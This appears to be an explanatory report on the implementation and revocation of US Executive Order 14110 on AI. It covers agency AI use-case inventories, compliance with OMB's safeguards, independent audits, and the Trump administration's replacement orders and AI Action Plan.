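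Brian Chen, policy director of the research group Data & Society, came closer to blaming the order. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) accepted that combining the two camps under the word "safety" was smart politics but feared it would narrow the available solutions. He compared it to President Harry Truman's promise to protect Black Americans from "lawless violence". Drawing on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, Chen argued that the phrase implied lawful violence was acceptable, and that reformers ended up improving police procedure. Similarly, he feared, activists who wanted to challenge constant data collection and the declining power of workers might end up arguing over audits and risk assessments.

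Chen was right that the order relied heavily on such procedures. But many of them came from the Blueprint, which civil-rights groups supported, rather than from the frontier-risk camp. If these procedures are too weak, removing the provisions on dangerous models would not have strengthened them.

In the essays by Newman and colleagues, law professor Veena Dubal complained that the order gave workers only guidelines and best practices, while it called for specific regulations in areas such as national security. That difference was real, but it doesn't show that the security provisions weakened the protections for workers. A statute arguably let Biden demand reports for national defense, and Dubal did not identify a similar power over workplace surveillance that he had chosen not to use.

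Safety advocates do not seem to have made the opposite complaint. Mowshowitz found one possible privacy restriction on AI "annoying and rather silly", but he was willing to accept it as part of a package of precautions. He disagreed instead with people who wanted no limits on large models.

The two agendas could have clashed over openness. Nikolas Guggenberger, another contributor to Newman and colleagues, explained that the right structure for the industry depends on which risks matter most. The government should keep a model in a few closely supervised hands if it could cause a catastrophe, but should spread the technology widely if the greater danger is that a few companies abuse their power. Biden's order required neither approach, and it imposed no licenses or restrictions on publishing models. This helps explain why both Narayanan and Kapoor and people who wanted licensing could welcome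 it.

Competition for staff and money was harder to avoid. In March 2024, Data & Society, the ACLU, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the AFL-CIO Technology Institute and others wrote to Raimondo about the AI Safety Institute. Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024) explains that the groups wanted the institute to cover the full range of algorithmic harms and not let newer concerns overshadow well-known ones. They were right to worry, since none of the institute's first published tests measured bias.

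## Did federal agencies follow the rules on their own AI?

Agencies followed the procedural rules fairly well, but many missed the December 2024 deadline for the minimum safeguards. They named Chief AI Officers, published plans and listed far more of their AI uses than before. However, OMB gave them extra time for 206 uses that could not meet the deadline. Most of the evidence comes from the agencies' own use-case inventories, which rarely show whether the safeguards protected anyone.

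### What a use-case inventory records

Trump's Executive Order 13960 required agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, and Congress wrote the requirement into law in 2022. Each entry covers a use rather than a product, so an agency that applies one face-recognition program to two jobs might list it twice.

In August 2024, OMB told agencies to report much more. Its *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) required them to give the purpose, expected benefits, outputs and development stage of each AI use, and to classify the use as rights-impacting, safety-impacting, both or neither. For uses in either category, they also had to report whether they had assessed the impact, tested the system in real conditions, obtained an independent evaluation and asked for an extension. Eric Hysen, Chief AI Officer of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS),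 reported in *AI at DHS* (2024) that the number of data fields at his department rose from 17 to 54.

Chief AI Officers also had to report any waivers, and any decision that a use OMB presumed to be rights-impacting or safety-impacting was neither. Agencies could withhold some information from the public, but not to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. The guidance did not cover national security systems, the intelligence agencies or most research, and it asked the Defense Department only for overall figures.

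### How much AI did agencies report?

The consolidated inventory for 2023 listed 710 AI uses, according to FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases*. Burgan's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700*, in the trade publication MeriTalk, gives the total as 757.

For 2024, the answer depends on which version of OMB's inventory is used. The first version of the *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), dated 17 December, lists 1,757 uses from 37 agencies, including 227 that were rights-impacting or safety-impacting. The updated version (2025), dated 23 January, lists 2,133 uses from 41 agencies, including 351 in those categories.

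The whole increase comes from the Departments of Justice, Education and Transportation and the National Credit Union Administration, which were all missing from the December file. Justice, which includes the FBI, accounts for all 124 of the additional rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses.

These are some of the figures from the January version:

| Agency | AI uses | Rights-impacting or safety-impacting | Share |
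|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 229 | 145 | 63% |
| Justice | 240 | 124 | 52% |
| Homeland Security | 183 | 34 | 19% |
| Agency for International Development | 137 | 17 | 12% |
| Social Security Administration | 23 | 9 | 39% |
| Health and Human Services | 271 | 4 | 1% |
| Interior | 180 | 0 | 0% |
| All 41 agencies | 2,133 | 351 | 16% |

Some independent regulators also reported their AI uses. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Securities and Exchange Commission listed 133 in total and classified only one as rights-impacting or safety-impacting.

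The growth since 2023 partly reflects better counting. The Department of Justice's *AI Use Case Inventory* reports 241 entries for 2024, a 1,507% increase, which implies that the department listed only 15 uses the year before, though it probably had many more. DHS went from 67 listed uses to 158 active ones, but Hysen wrote that staff had searched for unlisted uses and that the older lists had included ideas nobody carried out and tools that were not AI.

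Even the 2024 totals sometimes differ between sources. Hysen counted 39 rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses at DHS, while OMB's file lists 34. The five uses missing from OMB's file may be the ones with extensions, but that is a guess.

### What happened at the December deadline?

According to Burgan, OMB extended the deadline of 1 December 2024 by up to a year for 206 uses of AI. Agencies most often wanted more time for independent evaluations, for reducing emerging risks and for impact assessments.

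The 206 uses with extensions cannot all be among the 227 in the December file, although Burgan presents them that way. DHS had 34 uses in that file and only five extensions, so at most 198 of the 227 could have had one. OMB's count probably included uses that were not yet in the public file, such as those at Justice.

If all 206 uses that received extensions appear in the January file, they make up 59% of its 351 rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses. At least 153 of them must have been at Veterans Affairs or Justice, because the other agencies had too few such uses to account for more than 53. Either way, extensions were common, although the federal chief information officer, Martorana (2025), wrote in *AI in Action* that OMB had granted them "in select cases".

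Martorana also reported that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the uses in the two categories, and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Agencies could still have needed many extensions, since missing a single practice was enough to require one. Her figures cover only the first 37 agencies, which did not include Justice.

Nearly half of the AI uses that OMB thought could affect people's rights had an established process for people to appeal the result, opt out in favor of a human alternative, or both. The rest had no such process, but they had not necessarily broken the rules, because the memo required these options only where practicable.

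OMB's summary totals omit how many uses agencies stopped and how many waivers they issued. Without a count of stopped uses, it is hard to judge how seriously agencies took the threat of a shutdown. An inventory entry marked "retired" is weak evidence that the rules led an agency to stop using a system, because the agency may have retired it for unrelated reasons.

### Faces, borders and translation at Homeland Security

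DHS reported better compliance than most agencies. It had 29 rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses in operation, and Hysen reported that 24 of them complied. OMB gave the other five an extension to December 2025, and Hysen issued no waivers.

Fourteen of the 29 involved recognizing or capturing faces. DHS had adopted its own directive on this technology in September 2023, before Biden signed the order. The directive requires testing, lets US citizens opt out of certain uses outside law enforcement, and prohibits officers from taking enforcement action based on face recognition alone. DHS rechecked its existing approvals against the 2024 memo, but the memo probably changed little for these systems.

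The five extensions covered a translation app for informal conversations, two tools that search social media, a body scanner, and a video tool that picks out faces for investigators to compare with federal databases. Hysen explained that DHS needed more information from vendors about training data, accuracy and monitoring. DHS planned to stop using one of the search tools, Fivecast ONYX, in 2025 because of its budget, not because of the rules.

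Hysen also decided that 27 uses that OMB presumed to be rights-impacting or safety-impacting were neither. One was the AI in surveillance towers along the border, which distinguishes people from similarly shaped objects. He reasoned that because agents review every alert before acting, the AI's output is not a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights.

Critics thought this interpretation was too narrow. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* argues that the towers exist to start a process that ends with officers detaining people. It also points out that the memo required only "a principal basis", so an important factor should be enough. It adds that people tend to defer to automated results.

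Hysen's view is defensible for the towers, because the AI does not judge who is a suspect. It is harder to defend for a translation tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was developing, which DHS also placed outside both categories. If the tool mistranslated an officer's explanation of a deadline, a migrant could lose legal rights.

The definition of AI caused a similar problem. ICE's Risk Classification Assessment program recommended certain detention decisions. DHS did not consider it AI, so the minimum practices did not apply, regardless of how much its recommendations affected people in custody.

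Even where DHS reported full compliance, outsiders often could not check. Customs and Border Protection gave the same explanation for every rights-impacting or safety-impacting use without an extension, saying that it had tested the system and reduced the risks but that the details might be too sensitive to publish. According to Just Security, these entries made up a third of such uses in operation at DHS, or about ten of the 24 that Hysen counted as compliant.

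One of them was CBP One, a phone app for asylum seekers that had reportedly failed to recognize some darker-skinned migrants. DHS had already published extensive details about the app's AI in a privacy assessment, so it is hard to believe that everything about its risks was secret.

### Why did Veterans Affairs report so many?

Most of the 145 rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses at Veterans Affairs (VA) were medical. A spokesperson told Nextgov that a large proportion of the department's AI uses were devices that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared and that had gone through the same testing as devices in other hospitals. OMB presumed that many medical uses belonged in both categories, so a high count at VA does not mean it was careless.

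It is less clear why the Department of Health and Human Services put only four of its 271 uses in either category. This may be partly because VA runs a national hospital system, while much of the health department's work is research, regulation and payment. But each department classified its own systems, so the totals don't show whether VA had riskier AI or applied the definitions more strictly.

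This also makes it risky to rank agencies by their inventories. An agency that classified nothing as rights-impacting or safety-impacting would have no missed deadlines to report, and would look better than one that applied those labels broadly and then asked for extensions.

### Chief AI Officers and their plans

The most systematic outside study came from Stanford researchers working with the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies operate. For *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) searched for the Chief AI Officers of 266 agencies and subagencies. They also scored compliance plans against 18 criteria, read budget requests and interviewed some of the officers anonymously. Their data ended on 20 October 2024, so the study does not cover the December deadline.

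Researchers found a publicly named officer at 80 of the 266 bodies (30%), including 33 of the 35 largest agencies. The 30% figure probably understates compliance, since some agencies may have told OMB whom they had chosen without announcing it.

Of the 80 chief AI officers, 71 already held another senior job, such as chief information officer. Some said combining the jobs was practical, especially in a small agency with little AI. Officers at larger agencies saw advantages in a full-time role, because questions from Congress, auditors and the press took up so much time. Only the Justice Department brought in someone from outside government, a professor of computer science.

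Thirty of the 35 largest agencies had published a compliance plan or a statement that they did not use AI covered by the memo. Compliance was much better than under Trump's 2019 order on AI, when only five of 40 agencies had published the required plans. Daniel Ho, who had tracked the earlier failures, co-wrote the study, so his team had no obvious reason to flatter the government.

The 42 plans that the researchers read were uneven. Twenty-five mentioned internal guidance on generative AI, but only 14 described safeguards for it and nine explained how the safeguards worked. EPIC was harsher, titling its own review *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*.

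Lack of funding was one likely reason. The Commerce Department described AI governance as "broadly unfunded". Outside the Defense Department, agencies that requested money for a Chief AI Officer's operations asked for $270,000 on average. Only 20 agencies asked for staff to support the officer, and apart from Defense none asked for more than nine people, which is few for an agency with dozens of systems to test and monitor.

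Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured formal compliance and could not tell whether it was effective. They warned of "compliance theater", in which officers concentrate on following the rules instead of leading their agencies' work on AI. They worried mainly that this would hold back innovation. Civil-rights groups had a different reason to worry, since an agency can complete an impact assessment without making a system any fairer.

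### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. It selected 13 of the order's requirements on managing AI and hiring specialists, and found that officials had fully implemented all 13 by June 2024. But these were tasks such as setting up a council of Chief AI Officers and issuing guidance, which an auditor can confirm without examining any AI systems.

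A separate GAO audit of DHS made eight recommendations, including that DHS verify the accuracy of its AI inventory. DHS agreed with all eight. In October 2024, it issued guidance for a more thorough review of inventory entries, and GAO marked the accuracy recommendation as implemented.

The department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, found that the civil-rights office had no formal framework for assessing AI and that the privacy office did not effectively track its required reviews, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*. Hysen had relied on both offices to check which uses were rights-impacting or safety-impacting, so these findings weaken confidence in his classifications.

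Congress required the Justice Department's inspector general to audit AI at the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration. Biometric Update's *FBI, DEA deployment of AI raises privacy, civil rights concerns* reports that the audit found ethical problems, inadequate regulation and possible effects on individual liberties. In its compliance plan, the department had promised a new program to measure how its rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI performed in real use.

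### A case where the rules changed something

ICE's Hurricane Score is the clearest example of the memo affecting a real system. The score estimates how likely a person is to stop complying with monitoring after release from immigration detention. It is based on information such as past violations, time in the monitoring program and whether the person has a travel document. Officers treat it as one of several factors in deciding how to handle a case.

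Hysen classified the score as rights-impacting, so ICE had to meet the minimum practices by the deadline or stop using the score. During the review, his team found that ICE had not tested it enough for bias. DHS and ICE then compared the scores with records of who had absconded, and checked whether accuracy differed by age, gender or country of origin. Hysen reported that they found no demographic bias and that ICE would keep repeating the test.

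This was an improvement, because ICE probably would not have run the test then without the deadline. The test doesn't prove the score is fair, because a score can be equally accurate across groups but make different kinds of errors for each, as in the 2016 dispute over court risk scores. Just Security also noted that a bias test does not address the other risks ICE had listed, such as unrepresentative training data.

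Wide public interest also led Hysen to tell Customs and Border Protection to apply the minimum practices to the border towers, although he had decided that the towers fell outside both categories. He gave the agency until 1 February 2025, but Trump revoked the order 12 days before that deadline.

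## How much of the order was carried out?

Agencies carried out most of the order, but few of the results were legally binding. The White House said agencies had completed every action due in the order's first year. Using public evidence, researchers at Stanford HAI could confirm 71% of the actions due by late April 2024.

### How Stanford counted 150 requirements

Researchers at Stanford divided the order into separate instructions and listed them in a public spreadsheet. Each row shows who was responsible, the deadline, and progress according to the White House, the responsible agency and Stanford.

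Stanford HAI had to use judgment in dividing the order's text into lines. It gave the duty to report models and the duty to report computing clusters a line each, but gave the whole national-security memorandum only one. Some lines cover text that isn't a requirement in the ordinary sense, such as the sentence that only encouraged two regulators to consider requiring bias checks on lending models.

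About two-thirds of the requirements come from the sections on safety, innovation and the government's own use of AI. The spreadsheet has 36 lines for innovation and competition, 30 for safety (section 4) and 14 for civil rights (section 7). These sections only roughly match the order's civil-rights and frontier-risk agendas, since the rules on government AI came from section 10. Stanford HAI counted 25 requirements for offices in the Executive Office of the President and 24 for the Commerce Department.

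Biden set deadlines for 108 of the 150 requirements. Ten of the deadlines fell before the end of 2023, and almost all fell within a year. In section 4, 27 of the 30 requirements had a deadline, compared with nine of the 14 in section 7, on civil rights. The other five were continuing duties, such as coordinating the enforcement of civil-rights law, or suggestions to independent bodies. Stanford's research on earlier AI orders found that requirements with deadlines were much more likely to be verifiably carried out, so the civil-rights section was easier to neglect.

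### White House claims and independent checks

| Point in time | White House claim | Stanford's check |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days (January 2024) | All actions due were complete | 11 of 21 confirmed (52%), 8 in progress, 2 without conclusive evidence |
| 180 days (April 2024) | All actions due were complete | 49 of 69 confirmed (71%), 11 in progress, 9 without conclusive evidence |
| 270 days (July 2024) | All actions due were complete, on schedule | None |
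| One year (October 2024) | All actions due were complete, on schedule, "more than one hundred in all" | None |

The White House made the January claim when its AI council met to review progress. It repeated the claim in its July *Fact Sheet* (2024), which also announced that Apple had joined the voluntary commitments. The October claim is in the anniversary *Fact Sheet* (2024).

Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* reports the two headline figures. The 69 requirements include the 21 from the first round. If work in progress counts as success, the results rise to 90% at 90 days and 87% at 180 days. Even the stricter figures were an improvement on Trump's first-term AI orders and a related 2020 law. Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* could verify implementation of less than 40% of their requirements.

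Stanford last updated its spreadsheet in June 2024, so the October claim never got the same line-by-line check. The later study by Wang and colleagues covered only Chief AI Officers, compliance plans and budgets.

The other main independent check is the GAO audit that rated 13 requirements as fully implemented. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that its auditors chose requirements with clear deliverables, which are easier to complete and check. The auditors also had agency documents that Stanford's researchers could not see.

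GAO's audit also shows that the White House was wrong about timing in at least one case. The General Services Administration had until January 2024 to issue a plan for approving AI cloud services faster. It issued the plan on 27 June, about five months late.

The claim is also doubtful for DNA screening. Agencies that fund life-sciences research had until 26 October 2024 to make their grantees buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed the screening framework. Four days after the deadline, the White House wrote that agencies "will require" this "starting in 2025". No grantee yet had to comply, though officials could argue that they had set the requirement on time and given it a later starting date.

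### Why the counts differ

The White House and Stanford were partly counting different things. About 102 of Stanford's 150 requirements had deadlines within a year, which fits the White House's "more than one hundred". The October claim therefore did not cover the 42 requirements without deadlines or the few due later. One of the later requirements, Axios noted, was to establish at least four new AI research institutes by April 2025.

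This distinction is easy to miss. In Brookings' *One year later, how has the White House AI executive order delivered* (2024), a collection of short comments, Courtney Radsch wrote that agencies had completed all 150 requirements "according to the administration's own report card", but the White House had not said that. GAO adds to the confusion by giving the order's total number of requirements as "more than 100".

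The early lists also included work that was not due. MeriTalk reported that the White House's January list of nearly 30 actions included three completed early and seven with no deadline. Stanford matched the 29 actions to 31 requirements on its own list, only 21 of which were due.

A larger source of disagreement was that the White House relied on what agencies told it, while Stanford wanted public proof other than the White House's own announcement. There was good reason to keep some of the work secret. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) points out that publishing agencies' assessments of how AI might endanger power grids or water supplies could create a security risk.

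Secrecy does not explain every gap. Stanford found no evidence beyond the White House's announcement that the Transportation Department had set up a working group on AI, though the subject is not especially sensitive. At least five of the requirements due by day 180 that Stanford could not verify concerned visas and immigration. Officials may still have acted on them. Two of the five only told the State Department to "consider" changing a list of skills for exchange visitors, and officials can consider a change without leaving a public record.

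The White House and Stanford disagreed about when a task was finished. Biden had told the Defense Department to sign a contract for a study of AI and biological risks. The White House counted the task complete once the department signed, but Stanford rated it "in progress" because the National Academies were still choosing a committee. The White House's reading is closer to the order's wording, but Stanford's rating is a better guide to whether anyone had studied the risk.

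### What a completed task was worth

Even a perfect count of completed tasks would be a poor measure of what the order achieved, because every task counts the same. The 13 tasks GAO rated as fully implemented include both the 2024 memo and a duty to "consider" giving priority to AI when awarding technology funds. GAO gave the duty that rating partly because officials said the board in charge had "verbally considered" it at two meetings.

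Stanford's spreadsheet also gives every requirement equal weight. The Justice Department met its first deadline under section 7 by convening civil-rights officials on 10 January 2024. The spreadsheet counts that meeting as much as the duty to report large models or the duty to report computing clusters.

Stanford counted the proposed rule on foreign customers of cloud companies as two implemented tasks. This was correct, because Biden had only told Commerce to *propose* two sets of regulations, and Commerce published a single proposal covering both. The rule never took effect. Stanford rated the reports from AI developers and cluster owners only as "in progress", although companies had to answer Commerce's survey. Anyone who read only the totals would therefore think Commerce had achieved more with the cloud rule than with the reports.

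A tally also leaves out work that went beyond the order, such as the creation of the AI Safety Institute, which the order never mentioned. Biden had asked the Treasury for a report on AI and cybersecurity in banking, and the department also brought financial regulators together for a two-day symposium. Aaron Klein praised the symposium in the Brookings collection, though he had some reason to be generous because Brookings co-hosted it.

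### The main outputs by legal force

This table sorts the main outputs by the force they had when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

| Output | Half | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI developers and computing providers | Frontier-risk | Binding on companies |
| The 2024 memo on agencies' use of AI | Civil-rights | Binding on agencies |
| Memo on buying AI | Civil-rights | Binding on agencies |
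| National-security memorandum and framework | Both | Binding on agencies |
| Quarterly reports on large models and clusters | Frontier-risk | Proposed rule, never finished |
| Checks on foreign cloud customers | Frontier-risk | Proposed rule, never finished |
| NIST's guide to generative AI risks | Both | Guidance |
| AI Safety Institute's advice on misuse | Frontier-risk | Draft guidance |
| Framework for screening synthetic DNA | Frontier-risk | Guidance, with a funding condition not yet in effect |
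| Safety guidelines for critical infrastructure | Frontier-risk | Guidance |
| HHS plan on state benefits | Civil-rights | Guidance |
| USDA framework on food benefits | Civil-rights | Guidance |
| Labor Department guide on contractors' hiring | Civil-rights | Guidance |
| HUD document on tenant screening | Civil-rights | Guidance |
| HUD document on housing advertisements | Civil-rights | Guidance |
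| Education Department toolkit for schools | Civil-rights | Guidance |
| Homeland Security study of AI and weapons | Frontier-risk | Report |
| Treasury study of AI and banking security | Frontier-risk | Report |
| Commerce study of open model weights | Frontier-risk | Report |
| National Academies study of biological risks | Frontier-risk | Report, published after the revocation |
| Justice Department study of AI in criminal justice | Civil-rights | Report |
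| AI Safety Institute | Frontier-risk | New institution |
| Board advising on AI in critical infrastructure | Frontier-risk | New institution |
| Council of Chief AI Officers | Civil-rights | New institution |
| HHS program to track clinical errors | Civil-rights | New institution |

The table leaves out three binding rules that the White House listed among its accomplishments. They concern discrimination in healthcare, openness about algorithms in health-record software, and fairness in automated home valuations. Regulators had proposed all three before Biden signed the order, so they are poor evidence of what it achieved.

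### Which half got further?

The civil-rights half of the order gained more legal force than the frontier-risk half. OMB finished its 2024 memo, which bound agencies, almost ten months before the order was revoked. Cameron Kerry of Brookings called OMB's guidance perhaps the order's most consequential product. On the frontier-risk side, the survey was mandatory, but the quarterly reporting requirement was still only a proposal when the order was revoked.

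The answer is different for what private companies had to do, because the survey was a new duty for AI companies and section 7 had no equivalent. In the same Brookings collection, Nicol Turner Lee wrote that the order's civil-rights provisions still lacked the enforcement needed for consistent protection.

By the 180-day mark, Stanford researchers had confirmed that agencies had met seven of the 12 requirements due under section 4 and four of the five due under section 7. They rated the other five in section 4 as in progress, but at least three of these involved information that officials had good reason to keep private. The comparison doesn't show that civil-rights officials worked harder or faster, because the numbers are small and secrecy affected the two sections unevenly.

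Differences in legal power explain more. OMB could instruct agencies directly, while Commerce had to publish proposals and take comments before it could regulate companies. Lack of time is a good explanation for the unfinished rule on quarterly reports, which Commerce proposed only four months before Biden left office. It is a weaker explanation for the cloud rule, which Commerce had proposed almost a year before the revocation.

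Whether a measure was legally binding also doesn't show how much it changed. Agencies got extra time to comply with the binding 2024 memo for many of their AI uses. HUD's guidance wasn't binding, but a landlord who read it might have dropped an unfair credit-score cutoff to avoid a lawsuit. The survey's effect is the hardest to judge because Commerce has kept the companies' answers secret.

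## How and why was the order revoked?

Trump promised to cancel Executive Order 14110 at a campaign rally in late 2023, within weeks of Biden signing it. On 8 July 2024, the Republican Party (2024) put the promise in its election platform, saying the order "hinders AI Innovation" and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology's development. The party did not say which provisions it meant. The Republican National Committee offered no further explanation, according to Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI-safety order* (2024).

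### The critics and their reasons

Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, attacked both halves of the order as one project. He called the Biden administration's AI safety standards "woke", according to FedScoop's *Trump orders review of Biden admin’s AI work*. In a July 2024 speech (the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*), he alleged "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of its regulators. He said AI companies hyped dangers that were "all theoretical", placed former employees in government to write the rules, and then applauded the resulting bureaucracy. He said the harms it was supposed to prevent ranged from disinformation and bias to "the entire annihilation of the human race".

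Republican attorneys general from 20 states had made a more legal argument in a February 2024 letter. According to the Utah Attorney General's summary, they argued that the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets a president order materials for military defense but not supervise the development of a new technology. Shaw (2024) reports in *State AGs warn Biden AI order could centralize control over tech* that they also called the reporting duty "merely a pretext" for finding out who was building models and pressing those developers to suit the administration.

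Representative Nancy Mace chaired a House hearing on the order in March 2024. In the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), she calls the use of the DPA "quite frankly, illegal" but welcomes the provisions on the government's own AI workforce and contracts. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a witness, objected to both the civil-rights and frontier-risk provisions because Congress had not authorized them. He thought the "open-ended language" on algorithmic discrimination and the DPA reports could each lead to a new regulatory regime.

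The critics agreed on little besides the reporting duty. Mace did not object to the sections on government AI that she mentioned, Thierer cared about who makes the law, and Cruz believed the whole safety agenda served large companies and the left.

### The January orders

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 with one line of Executive Order 14148, which canceled 78 of Biden's actions. Its text, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), lists the AI order between one on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. Trump justified the list by attacking diversity, equity and inclusion, open borders and "climate extremism", without mentioning AI. He also revoked Executive Order 14091, the racial-equity order on which Biden had built part of the AI order.

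A former White House science adviser who helped shape Biden's approach called the revocation a "politically motivated repeal with no thoughtful replacement", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

On 23 January, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it he gave a reason specific to AI: the country needed systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He then set out three tasks:

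- **Review:** Three White House advisers had to examine everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Where an action conflicted with the goal of American "global AI dominance", the agency had to suspend, revise or rescind it, or propose to, as far as the law allowed. If that took time, officials had to grant whatever exemptions they could in the meantime.
- **OMB's memos:** OMB had 60 days to revise its two memos on how agencies use and buy AI. It replaced both on 3 April, ten days late.
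- **Action plan:** The advisers had 180 days to write a new national plan for AI.

Trump did not identify any requirement that had held back an AI company. Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, told Fortune (2025) that the second order was "a placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy.

### Why the rules did not disappear with the order

Revoking an executive order withdraws the president's instruction, but it does not undo what officials have already done if they had other legal authority to do it.

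A final regulation is the hardest to remove. An agency normally has to propose the repeal, take public comments and justify the change, as Divyansh Kaushik, then at American Policy Ventures, told Defense One. An OMB memo stays in force until OMB replaces it, and the 2024 memo also rested on two acts of Congress. Guidance is the easiest to withdraw because an agency can usually just announce the withdrawal, but someone still has to decide to do it. The AI Safety Institute survived because the Commerce Department had created it under older powers, as Americans for Responsible Innovation explained.

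David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law warned in 2024 that revocation would leave agencies "flying blind" about bias in their own systems. Revocation did not have that effect immediately, because the 2024 memo bound agencies for another ten weeks.

Most of the deadlines in Biden's order had also passed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* concludes that the repeal itself "had little substantive impact" and that the review would matter more. This is right about the law, but Gastfriend said that in practice agencies had frozen their unfinished AI work within days of the repeal.

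### What happened to the frontier-risk half

The only major requirement that ended immediately was for the Commerce Department to collect reports from AI companies. A trade-association source had predicted this in 2024, telling Defense One that, apart from the continuing reports under the Defense Production Act, the effect of a repeal would "likely be inconsequential". Commerce could still have used its general power to survey industries to ask AI developers about their models, but it no longer had to, and the rule that would have made the reports quarterly remained unfinished.

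Trump's officials were more supportive of testing than Cruz's speeches might suggest. At his confirmation hearing for commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick compared AI standards with the department's "gold standard" for cybersecurity and said the same model would be "very effective", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump reestablishes AI Wild West with executive order*. The institute was renamed under him that June.

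### What happened to the civil-rights half

The civil-rights half of the order lost its guidance piece by piece, often through decisions that were not about AI. On 21 January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 11246, the 1965 order under which the Labor Department enforced rules against race and sex discrimination by federal contractors. That removed most of the basis for the department's guide to AI in hiring. In May, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents at once, including its 2024 opinion on background checks. Akselrod and Venzke wrote for the ACLU that in its first weeks the Trump administration had "begun to demolish the foundations" of safe and responsible AI.

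Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", made a deeper change on 23 April 2025. It told agencies to give low priority to enforcing any law insofar as it creates liability for disparate impact, and to review pending cases that relied on that theory. Trump argued that the threat of liability pushes businesses to balance their results by race, and that this is itself a kind of discrimination.

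After April 2025, a renter rejected because of a credit-score cutoff could expect little help from federal investigators if her case depended on the cutoff's unequal effects. She could still sue under the Fair Housing Act, because an executive order cannot repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court. But she would have to find a lawyer and obtain the evidence about the screening model herself. Trump's argument is weaker than usual in a case like hers, because the landlord can defend the cutoff as necessary and does not need a racial quota.

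On 23 July, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which lets agencies buy language models only if they meet two principles. Models must be "truth-seeking", which includes being accurate and acknowledging uncertainty, and show "ideological neutrality", which rules out answers slanted toward what Trump called dogmas such as DEI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, openly acknowledged the government's leverage, telling senators that most developers were "beyond excited" to supply it with models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Budd, Commerce Committee Colleagues Highlight Need to Bolster U.S. leadership*.

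Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of The Leadership Conference, the civil-rights coalition, replied that "there is no such thing as woke AI", only AI that discriminates and AI that works. She called the order "a license to discriminate for profit". That overstates the order's effect, because it covers what federal agencies buy and does not change discrimination law. Her better point is that a model that wrongly rejects qualified applicants or borrowers is a bad product, whatever its politics. A rule about chatbots' opinions does not address those errors.

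Some opponents of Biden's order also disliked the Trump administration's order on "woke AI." The R Street Institute, where Thierer works, praised the administration's light-touch plan for AI but worried that this order was government overreach.

### What the AI Action Plan kept and dropped

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on the same day. Michigan Public's *Trump aims to get rid of AI regulations and finance exports* (2025) describes its purpose as winning a global race, partly by removing rules that developers see as obstacles. These included measures on diversity and climate change. Yet the plan contained a good deal of the frontier-risk half:

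| Subject | Biden's order and the work under it | Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests for weapons and cyber risks** | AI Safety Institute tested models with developers' consent | The renamed institute does the same |
| **Synthetic DNA** | Federally funded researchers would buy only from suppliers that screened orders | The same condition, with real enforcement, and suppliers sharing data on suspicious customers |
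| **Keeping AI under control** | Escape from human control was one of three named dangers | Research on making models easier to understand and control |
| **Company reports** | Mandatory for the largest models | Nothing comparable |
| **Discrimination** | Guidance for landlords, employers, states and others | Nothing comparable |
| **NIST's risk framework** | Companion guide covered bias and misinformation as well as weapons | Remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change |

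The plan kept the order's concern about dangerous models but not the duty Biden had placed on the companies building them. It kept very little of the civil-rights half, though the safeguards for government AI survived separately in the 2025 memo.

### Do the stated reasons fit the order?

Republicans gave three main reasons for the repeal: the order burdened innovation, gave the government control over AI, and imposed an ideology.

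The order placed little burden on AI companies while it lasted. Its one new binding demand on them was for information, and it applied to very few. Mace told her hearing that developers had to notify the government if they were "even considering" new AI systems, which was untrue for almost all developers. She also cited a stronger objection from John Villasenor of Brookings, that putting details of the most valuable models and computing clusters in one government office could create a "target list" for foreign spies and hackers. Secrecy rules do not stop hackers, and federal agencies have lost sensitive data before. Critics could also reasonably fear that reporting would grow into heavier requirements, though that is an objection to a later policy.

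The charge of government control has less support in the order's text. Commerce could not refuse a company permission to train or release a model, though the attorneys general wrote of a "gatekeeping function". Their legal objection to the use of the DPA was more serious, and the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, shared it. Trump did not rely on that objection in either January order.

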